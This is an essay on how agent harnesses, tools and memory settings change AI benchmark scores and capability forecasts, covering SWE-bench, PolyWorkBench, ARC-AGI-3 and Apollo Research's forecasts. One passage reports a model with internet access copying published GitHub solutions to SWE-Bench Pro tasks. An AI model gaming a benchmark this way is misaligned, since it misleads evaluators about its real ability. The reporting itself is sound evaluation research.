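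The irrelevant sentences don't seem to cause the loss of accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a problem of noisy text. On the original problems, without the added sentences, the calculator lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 93.2% to 75.4%, a bigger loss than on the full set. The two Qwen models also lost more accuracy on the original problems than on the full set.

The calculator helps little on problems this easy, and the models are small or from 2025. On questions that required combining facts from several texts, the same procedure lowered scores by only 0.6 to 2.5 points. The result agrees with the tests in which an interpreter hurt models on word problems they could already solve. It doesn't carry over to long multiplication, where the calculator supplies an ability the model may lack.

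In the Qwen models, the most common failure was stopping before doing enough calculations. The proposed remedy is a small classifier that decides, when the model is about to answer, whether it should make another tool call first. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 69.1% on a held-out set of problems. Adding a step in which the model reviews each calculation raised it to 74.9%, closing about three quarters of the original gap to its score without tools. Qwen3-32B improved from 73.3% to 77.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini gained less than one point. All three still did better with written reasoning and no calculator.

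### Correct results that models ignore

The opposite of adopting a wrong result is discarding a right one. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give the example of finding the smallest distance from the origin to the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. With $u = x^2$, the squared distance is

$$u + \left(\tfrac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \tfrac{u^2}{4} - 8u + 81 ,$$

which is smallest at $u = 16$, where it equals 17. The model's program returned 17, but its written reasoning had arrived at 18, and it answered 18.

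The researchers used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to write code as they reason. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the reasoning and the program's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept the result of its own reasoning. For each of the four models on each of the four problem sets, at least 15% of the wrong answers came after the program had returned the right answer. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so these figures may not hold for today's leading systems.

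Their remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it has just written. For each token of the program, the harness takes the highest probability that the model assigned to any token, then calculates the geometric mean:

$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n} .$$

For a three-token program with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, $C$ is about 0.956. If $C$ is at least 0.96, the harness inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, it tells the model to improve the code or rethink its approach. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model, without retraining. A 32-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%.

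These models kept their own answers when correct programs contradicted them, while the models tested by Yang and colleagues gave up correct answers for altered outputs. A single model could do badly on both measures, since one is how often wrong solutions contain an ignored result and the other is how often models accept altered outputs. The instructions also push models in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues told models to use the executor, whereas the prompt for two of the models that Xu and colleagues studied describes the program's output as "only auxiliary" and allows the model to disbelieve it.

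A remedy for one failure can therefore make the other worse. The confidence score measures how sure the model was of its code, so it can't show whether a correct program's output was altered on its way back to the model. In the altered-output test, a confident model would have been told to trust the wrong number.

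## How much of a score belongs to the harness

Xu and colleagues changed only the harness and raised their models' accuracy by up to 7.5 points. On a leaderboard that lists scores by model name, that gain would appear to come from the model. Researchers separate the model's effect from the harness's by running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks.

What the harness adds also matters. Some harnesses contain knowledge of the task that a developer wrote in beforehand, such as the rules of a game. Others keep information that the model would lose between steps. A harness may simply provide a fair interface, which shows the task clearly and sends error messages back to the model. A score that depends on built-in knowledge of one task is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one.

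### A new model version or a new harness

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 67 office tasks that mix several languages, such as contract reviews and production reports. Each model ran in four harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the same files and 30 minutes per task. A program then checked the finished files, and the score is the weighted share of checks they passed.

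| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Gain from changing harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.612 | 0.797 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.698 | 0.923 | 0.225 |
| Gain from the newer model | 0.086 | 0.126 | |

Moving from Codex to Claude Code raised the score about twice as much as moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. The newer model also gained 0.04 more from the change of harness than the older one did, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

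These scores come from the best of three runs. If each model instead gets credit for its best attempt at each task, the gap between the harnesses shrinks to 0.062 for Opus 4.7 and 0.141 for Opus 4.8. Some of the original gap therefore came from inconsistency, since the models could do more in Codex than a single run showed.

The harness affected other models differently. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four harnesses, and GLM-5.2 did best in Codex. All four harnesses are general-purpose, so built-in knowledge of these tasks probably doesn't explain the differences in scores. Claude may work well with Claude Code because Anthropic makes both, but the experiment doesn't test this. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher in a harness called Hermes than in OpenAI's own Codex.

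A full grid of models and harnesses allows a more exact split. The score of model $m$ in harness $h$ is

$$s_{mh} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{mh} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all scores, $a_m$ is how far the model's own average lies from it, $b_h$ is the same for the harness, and $c_{mh}$ is whatever remains. The variance of the scores is then the sum of the variances of the three parts. For the 32 scores in *PolyWorkBench*, the model accounts for 44% of the variance, the harness for 18% and the interaction for 38%. With only one score per pair, the interaction includes luck.

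### The argument for disclosure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless the publisher discloses the harness. They accept comparisons that either run every model in the same fully specified harness or vary the harness in a grid and report how much of the variance comes from each part. A shared harness gives a clean ranking, but the ranking holds only for that harness, and any single choice suits some models better than others.

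Zhang and colleagues base the proposal on a claim they call the binding constraint thesis, which holds that for long tasks, differences between harnesses are often at least as large as differences between leading models of comparable ability. The harness controls what the model sees and remembers at each step, and when it learns that a command has failed. They therefore conclude that recovery from errors is a property of the harness and that a better model doesn't improve it.

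The main example is SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. In SEAL, the best and worst of the six leading models were 4.9 points apart. Changing the harness therefore moved Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, about twice that gap.

This comparison has weaknesses. The six models scored close together partly because they were all leading models, and a strong and a weak model would have differed more. The figures also come from a public leaderboard run by Morph, not from a controlled experiment. Copied solutions are another problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model with internet access copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those results held up with GitHub blocked.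 If Claude Code had internet access and SEAL didn't, copying could explain some of the 9.5 points.

The gaps are larger on a small version of another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for repairing code, and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively. SWE-Agent contains no information about the individual tasks, but because it is specialized for code repair, it adds more to a score than a neutral interface would.

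### When the harness mainly changes the cost

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks and blocked internet access while the agents worked. They ran three open-weight models on the remaining 642 tasks in three harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest in brackets.

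| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

The choice of harness hardly changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent (2.6 million) as in Pi (1.3 million), but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness. These results suggest that a company choosing a harness for such a model should compare costs first.

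However, the scores leave little room for a difference, since a model that already solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most four points from a better harness. Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied by 7.5 points on the full set and by 22 points (11 tasks) on the 51 hardest tasks. The experiment also left out Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses with the largest gaps in *PolyWorkBench*.

### Rankings that reverse

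*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of leading models. It tested five models in four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and also tested OpenAI's models in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, each model attempted each of 63 tasks once. The table gives the number solved.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
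|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 | 7 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 18 |

Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and lost to it in the other three harnesses. Its lead of five tasks in OpenHands could be luck, but its deficit of 19 in Pi is too large to be. Models didn't reliably do best in their own maker's harness. Claude got its highest score in Claude Code on two of the three sets of tasks, and GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex.

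The logs show some of the reasons. Pi sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs in Pi ended with a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands in Pi, which protected it from such hangs. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions. This rule stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request with the content missing.

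In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a script that left an image editor waiting for input forever. In the Pi harness, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. The openJiuwen harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then worked out the cause, found that the script had already saved the finished image, and passed. openJiuwen supplied only the timeout and the error message, so the failure in Pi is not evidence that Kimi K3 can't recover.

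These logs partly contradict the claim that the harness is responsible for recovery. The model started 180 of 192 sampled responses to error signals on its own initiative. The harness has to report the failure, but the model then has to act on it. Some models also set time limits before anything goes wrong.

A higher cost per task didn't mean better results. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi, where it did best, and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved five fewer tasks.

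Applying the same variance split to all three grids shows why studies reach opposite conclusions. The shares are calculated from the published scores, with rounding.

| Grid | Model | Harness | Interaction and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PolyWorkBench*, 8 models in 4 harnesses | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 3 models in 3 harnesses | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, 5 models in 4 harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
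| Terminal-Bench 4, only Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 42% | 13% | 46% |

On Terminal-Bench 4, the model's share falls by half when the grid includes only the two strongest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro never solved more than six of the 63 tasks in any harness, and including a model that weak makes the choice of model look decisive. Zhang and colleagues' thesis holds for the two strongest models but not across the whole range, which is consistent with their limiting it to comparable models. The harness's own share is small in every grid because no harness is best for every model. For models of similar strength, the fit between model and harness matters more than the harness itself.

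### Do harness effects shrink as models improve?

If better models need less help, harness effects should fade. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reviews studies on both sides of this question. Hu and colleagues compared ten models in mini-swe-agent and OpenCode on repairing reported software faults, and found that the stronger models gained less from the better harness. Park and colleagues found that accuracy depended mostly on the model, while the harness changed the cost by up to 2.6 times. A theorem by Gai and colleagues also suggests that a larger model can close the gap on tasks it can represent directly.

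Other studies found that more capable models sometimes gain more from the harness. Starace compared three harnesses and five models on GAIA, a test of general assistants, after preregistering the prediction that better models would depend less on the harness. But at the harder level, the most capable model gained the most. Hu and colleagues found that harness gains grew with the model's ability on open-ended work in a code repository.

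Wang and Huang tested four small models, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, in five harnesses, one of which they had built. They concluded that their data couldn't settle the question, because the limits of the scoring scale distort the trend in the gap between harnesses. If one harness demands a format that no small model can produce, models of every size score near zero in it, and the gap widens as the models improve in the other harnesses. If models get perfect scores in two harnesses, the gap between those two disappears.

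The size of a harness's effect also depends on the unit of measurement. If a harness halves every model's failures, a weak model that fails 40% of tasks gains 20 percentage points, and a strong one that fails 4% gains 2. The strong model's gain is a tenth as large in points, but the harness removes the same share of failures from both.

For very small models, the harness can determine whether any work gets done. In Wang and Huang's earlier paper, *Mingbird* (2026), a model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 in their harness and 0.271 in the best of three rivals. Most runs in the rival harnesses stopped within two minutes, although they were allowed at least 90. Wang and Huang built both the harness and the test tasks, so an independent test might find a smaller gap. Their later paper traced much of the benefit at 0.75 billion parameters to one rule that blocks repeated actions.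 Removing it lowered the score by 0.411. Such a rule contains no facts about the task, but it makes up for the lack of a skill that larger models often have.

Among leading models, how much a score depends on the harness doesn't seem to be related to the model's strength. Opus 4.8 depended more on the harness than the weaker GLM-5.1 did, while on the repaired coding tasks Inkling depended on it more than the stronger Kimi K3 did. Judging by the Terminal-Bench 4 logs, specific behaviors seem to matter more, such as whether a model sets time limits or sends incomplete requests.

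### ARC-AGI-3 and its rule against special harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is the clearest case of a dispute over what a harness may add. A system plays unfamiliar games on coloured grids of 64 by 64 cells, without being told what the objects are, what the controls do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels count for more.

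The score rewards economy of moves. If a human reference player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the system needs $a$, the level score is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\tfrac{h}{a}\right)^2\right) .$$

A system that takes twice as many actions as the reference player scores 25%. The reference player is the second best of ten people trying the game for the first time, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that humans can solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March. A player can solve a game without scoring 100% on it, and OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

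For the official leaderboard, the foundation gave every model the same instructions and no custom harness, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built a system for the task. A test with Duke University supported this rule. With a hand-written harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness had supplied task knowledge that didn't transfer. The 97.1% score also shows that the model could read the grid and send valid moves, so the interface didn't hold it back on the known game. The test covered only two games, so it provides little evidence about harnesses that contain no knowledge of a particular game.

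Task knowledge can also enter through training. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% under the official rules, against 7.8% for the previous record holder, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 and statistically tied with two other models. That would fit training on similar puzzles, but doesn't show that Anthropic trained on them.

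### Two settings that tripled a score

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders object that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move in a game. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

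OpenAI changed the harness so that it kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old messages (compaction) instead of deleting them. These changes to the model's memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Neither setting contains anything about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex.

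A human player remembers earlier moves and the reasons for them without special help, which is a good argument that the official harness made the test harder for the model than for people. But OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Opus 5's official 30.2% comes from games that the foundation keeps private, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also tested only its own model with the new settings.

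Chollet replied that the rules bar harnesses with knowledge of the benchmark but not general settings that a provider offers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he finds such settings acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize has since adopted two test conditions, described in its *Official Testing Policy*. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context, including hidden reasoning that carries over between requests. Tools such as code execution are off by default in official tests.

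On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the new model's results in both, using games that the foundation doesn't publish.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Gain in points | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
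| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points. Scores in the Standard harness depended heavily on the reasoning setting, while the lowest score with the adapter was 96.7%. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Each figure comes from a single run, which may be why, in the Standard harness, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with a little.

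The adapter supplied memory, as OpenAI's two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning, so they can't check what the model carried from move to move. But the model produced that reasoning while playing, and nothing in the adapter's description suggests built-in knowledge of the games. The adapter therefore masks most of the failures Astra shows in the Standard harness, and they could return in a product that discards the reasoning between requests.

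ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models under one minimal interface, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It keeps the adapter to measure what a model can do with the memory its provider designed for it. The Standard harness is the same for every provider, but it lowers the performance of a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning more than that of a model that writes good notes.

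Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which TNW had also printed without explaining that the harnesses differed. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in the model.

### Code, rules and the choice of interface

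ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that goes beyond memory by letting the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find paths, handle combat and predict how the guards would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, completed every level in the company's own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If it holds up, it suggests that Astra isn't the only model whose official score understates what it can do in a harness.

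*Schema* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the 25 public games. Its agent builds a model of each game's rules, and the harness checks revisions against the moves already recorded. In one case without this check, a revision predicted the current level better but cut agreement with earlier moves from 97.7% to 65.2%. The harness goes beyond memory by supplying a method for finding the rules, though not the rules themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on the same games from letting the system revise its own memory, skills and tools.

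Even a plain interface involves choices. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) notes that a harness can show a game as an image, a grid of symbols, a list of objects or a list of what changed after the last move, and that the benchmark doesn't prescribe any of these. A list of objects saves the model some of the work of identifying them, and a list of changes shows it the effect of its last move. Neither contains the rules of the game, but both make them easier to find, so two harnesses with no task knowledge can still give the same model different amounts of help.

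## Should a forecast be about the model or the system?

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one of ARC Prize's harnesses and 99.9% in the other. A prediction of "Astra's score" could have been right or badly wrong, depending on which harness counted. A forecaster can avoid this by deciding beforehand whether the forecast is about the trained network, with as little software around it as possible, or the system that people will use.

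### The case for forecasting systems

Most people who forecast AI care about its effects. The argument for forecasting systems depends on the premises that these effects come from the systems companies deploy, that these systems normally have their tools, that their models normally use the tools correctly, and that a weakness hidden by a tool affects only the task the tool handles. If all of this is true, a model's failures at long multiplication matter little, just as an accountant's failures at mental arithmetic do.

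It is hard to dispute that effects come from deployed systems. A network does nothing until software gives it text and picks tokens from its output, so even a test of "the model" measures a small system. Forecasters still have to choose which system to forecast, because the same weights can run in a chat product, a voice assistant and a bank's internal agent. For dangerous uses, the system that matters may be one that an attacker builds with a harness the model's maker never tested.

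Tools are normally available in the leading chat products and coding agents, but administrator settings or spending limits can disable them. It is unclear how often this happens in commercial products.

Whether models use their tools correctly depends on the task. GPT-5.5 called the calculator every time it had to square a long number, but many models in Soni's test skipped calls they needed. On this evidence, a forecaster can rely on correct tool use only for obvious calculations in a harness that the maker trained the model to use.

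The claim that a hidden weakness affects only the task the tool handles has the least support. Counting capacity correlates with the length of tasks that agents complete, which suggests that the weakness may affect other work too, although the correlation can't show a cause. The steps around a tool call provide more direct evidence, since models miscopy lists into programs and make up inputs that no tool has supplied.

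A forecast about one well-defined calculation should be about the system, because all the premises nearly hold. For a job with dozens of steps, some of them done without a tool, a forecaster also needs an estimate of the network's own error rate.

### The case for forecasting models

One reason to forecast models is that a fixed, simple test gives a steadier quantity to extrapolate. A developer can replace a harness in a week, and a leaderboard that accepts any harness mixes harness changes with progress in the models. The coding benchmark SWE-bench has a main leaderboard that accepts any kind of system and a separate "Bash Only" comparison that runs every model in the same minimal loop with a command line.

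Comparing models run in different harnesses can overstate progress. In Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in a plain command-line harness, while GPT-5.4 scored only about 4 points higher (54.7% against 50.5%). If a chart showed GPT-5 in the plain harness and GPT-5.4 in Codex, 25 points of the apparent improvement would be points that GPT-5 could also gain by switching to Codex. The gap also varies within one generation. GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly below GPT-5.4 mini in the plain harness and slightly above it in Codex, so a forecaster can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a constant.

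Tests of the model can also give better evidence about unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize tested a harness with built-in knowledge of one game, and it gave no benefit on an unfamiliar game. This is an argument against harnesses built for one task, but it applies less to a code interpreter, which works on any problem that someone can turn into a program.

The strongest reason to forecast the model is that tests without tools show where failures will return if the tools break. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both squared every long number correctly when they had to use a calculator, but without one GPT-5.5 got 81% right and GPT-OSS-120B got 11%. A company that expects its calculator to fail sometimes should strongly prefer GPT-5.5, even though a forecast of the systems' scores would be the same for both.

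Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolating trends works for tasks that AI already does with some competence but fails for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which includes none of the abilities that stood out by 2025, such as programming and answering questions. For tasks that AI can't yet do, he recommends estimating their intrinsic difficulty, for example from the computation and training data that a human brain needs.

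Long multiplication fits his warning, because someone who extrapolated only from direct answers would have missed the jump that came from written reasoning. A trend for "the model" therefore depends on its reasoning setting, and a change in how models normally work can break the trend as easily as a new harness can.

### What later tools can add

A test of the model alone also understates what the model may do later. Tom Davidson and colleagues made this argument in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which surveys improvements that developers can add after the main training run, including tools, better prompts, harnesses and methods for choosing among several answers. They compared these improvements by estimating how much more computation the original training would have needed to produce the same gain.

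Most of the improvements raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. When an improvement required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A score on release day is therefore closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of what people will eventually do with the model. Anyone who uses such a score to decide whether a model is safe to release needs a margin for tools that don't exist yet.

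A more recent estimate is in months of model progress instead of computation. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews tournaments in which bots predict world events. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate harnesses beat a plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. The best models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so this lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. Differences between harnesses appeared only once most of the bots used a leading model, so in this case a good harness didn't make up for a weak model.

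These gains justify adding a margin to a forecast, but not a fixed one. They vary between models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and tools sometimes lower scores, as they did for Qwen3 on expert science questions. A forecaster can add a range based on past gains on similar tasks, and should widen it for models that nobody has yet tried in a strong harness.

### Apollo Research's two forecasts

In February 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and MATS, a research training programme, published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). They made separate forecasts for basic and strong harnesses on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), Cybench (security competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research), partly because scores differed so much between harnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet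 solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the researchers' own simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

The method has two steps. It first extrapolates the models' general strength, measured by their Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two answers and pick the better one. It then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

$$\text{Elo} = c\,t + d, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u\,\text{Elo} + v)}} .$$

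Here $t$ is the release date, and the researchers fitted the other four numbers to past results. The first equation describes the leading models and is the same for every harness. The second depends on the harness, so the basic and strong forecasts have different values of $u$ and $v$.

For the basic forecast on SWE-bench Verified, the team ran 17 models in a harness with a command line, a Python session and a file editor, and capped each run at 50 messages and two million tokens. The strong forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. It is meant to track the actual frontier, but nearly every data point in it comes from a different harness.

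Apollo Research's web summary (2025), published under the same title, gives the predictions for January 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best results achieved in any harness by the end of 2025, along with the median prediction of 421 survey respondents for the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Basic harness, predicted | Strong harness, predicted | Survey median | Best result, end of 2025 |
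|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The strong forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The method's typical error on older question-and-answer benchmarks was about 9.5 points, so the SWE-bench Verified miss is ordinary and the Cybench miss is large. Apollo had noted that few people had tried to build good harnesses for Cybench. Later work on harnesses may explain part of the miss, though the survey's forecasters also underestimated Cybench scores. The 87% prediction for SWE-bench Verified was also ambitious, since that was the share of problems solved by at least one of the models Epoch had tested.

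The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. That result beat the basic forecast by a wide margin, but the researchers had made no strong forecast to compare it with. They had expected models to reach the expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

The basic forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 54%, can't be checked exactly because nobody reran the researchers' own harness. The closest comparison is SWE-bench's Bash Only test, which uses a plain harness. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 came first on that test with 76.8% and the tenth model scored 70.0%. The forecast was therefore about 23 points below the best model's score.

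The gap between harnesses shrank as well. In early 2025, the odds of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solving a task were 3.3 times as high in the best public harness as in the simple one. The forecasts for January 2026 implied a ratio of 5.7, but the two results from around that time, 80.9% and 76.8%, give a ratio of 1.3. The limit at 100% doesn't explain the change, because odds adjust for how little room high scores have to rise. However, the simple harnesses differ, and the models may too.

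Reasoning is the most likely cause. Apart from one result with OpenAI's o1 in a strong harness, the models behind the forecast did not reason at length before answering, and Apollo warned that its predictions might therefore be too low. Nine of the ten leading models in the February test ran with high reasoning. The researchers had kept the harness simple to measure a steady quantity, but the models inside it began to work differently.

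The choice of harness also shifted the predicted date by about 22 months. The researchers expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with a strong harness and in January 2028 with a basic one. Quoting either date without naming the harness would omit the most important assumption.

The two-step method, which extrapolates the models' strength and then converts it into what a particular kind of system will achieve, is still a good compromise. But the result for the plain harness shows that the conversion can go out of date within a year, so forecasters need to refit it whenever models start to work in a new way.

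### Marcus and hybrid systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of relying on neural networks alone, has recommended neurosymbolic AI for 25 years. This approach combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs, and he thinks the success of systems with tools settles the argument over it. In his April 2026 post *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he says that advance is Anthropic's Claude Code, and that it is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

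Marcus's evidence is leaked source code from Claude Code. At its centre he found a 3,167-line file containing a large set of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points and up to 12 levels of nesting. He also counts code interpreters as hybrids, since a symbolic program does part of the work when a model calls code. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, makes the scholarly version of the case, arguing that scale is not enough and that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

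He is partly right about arithmetic. When a model sends a multiplication problem to Python, an exact program does the calculation, which removes errors that years of building larger networks had not removed. The claim that Claude Code's success doesn't come from scaling is much weaker. In plain harnesses with little beyond a command line, the best score on SWE-bench Verified is now more than twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so most of that gain came from the models. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 from Codex to Claude Code did raise its score in *PolyWorkBench*, but both harnesses contain a lot of ordinary program code, so the presence of symbolic rules can't explain the difference.

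A file's length is also a poor guide to what it contributes. Most rules in a harness decide which tool to run or when to stop, and contain no knowledge of the problem. One reader, supporting Marcus, replied to the post that companies had surrounded generative models with symbolic rules almost from the start, including a filter for GPT-3 that matched strings of text. But if earlier, weaker products were also hybrids, being a hybrid can't be why Claude Code did better.

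Marcus's older claim about networks alone has partly failed. In *Math is hard*, he discussed a two-billion-parameter model that got only 85% of five-digit products right after training on 50 million arithmetic examples, and he concluded that language models on their own "remain stuck". Three models in *Sketchpad* have since solved every 20-digit product they were given, with reasoning and apparently without tools. But his stricter demand, that a network learn a procedure that works at any length, remains unmet, and the same models still made mistakes on very long sums.

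Other researchers reject hybrids altogether. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, as saying that adding a more hand-made symbolic element is "probably a mistake". He thinks general methods that use more computation eventually beat knowledge that people build in by hand. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Sutton's argument is a good objection to a harness that contains the rules of one game, but a Python interpreter contains no such knowledge, and a model can benefit from one without any change to how it learns.

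Someone who predicted that language models would never multiply reliably and someone who predicted that AI would soon do it could both cite a chatbot with a code interpreter as proof. The first prediction was about the model alone, while the second allowed for tools. If a forecasting question is vague about whether tools count, a forecaster can lose a bet by assuming the wrong configuration.

### The cost of leaving out the configuration

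Consider the question "Will a frontier model multiply 20-digit numbers reliably?" It doesn't state whether the model may use tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that the person who judges the outcome will allow them. The chance that a model passes is 0.99 with tools and 0.3 without. The right forecast is then

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.714 .$$

The Brier score measures a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has probability $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected score is

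$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2 .$$

A forecast of 0.714 has an expected score of 0.714 × 0.286, or 0.204. Answering 0.3 on the assumption that the judge will forbid tools adds $(0.3 - 0.714)^2$, or 0.171, for an expected score of 0.376. Answering 0.99 on the assumption that tools are allowed causes a smaller increase, to 0.280.

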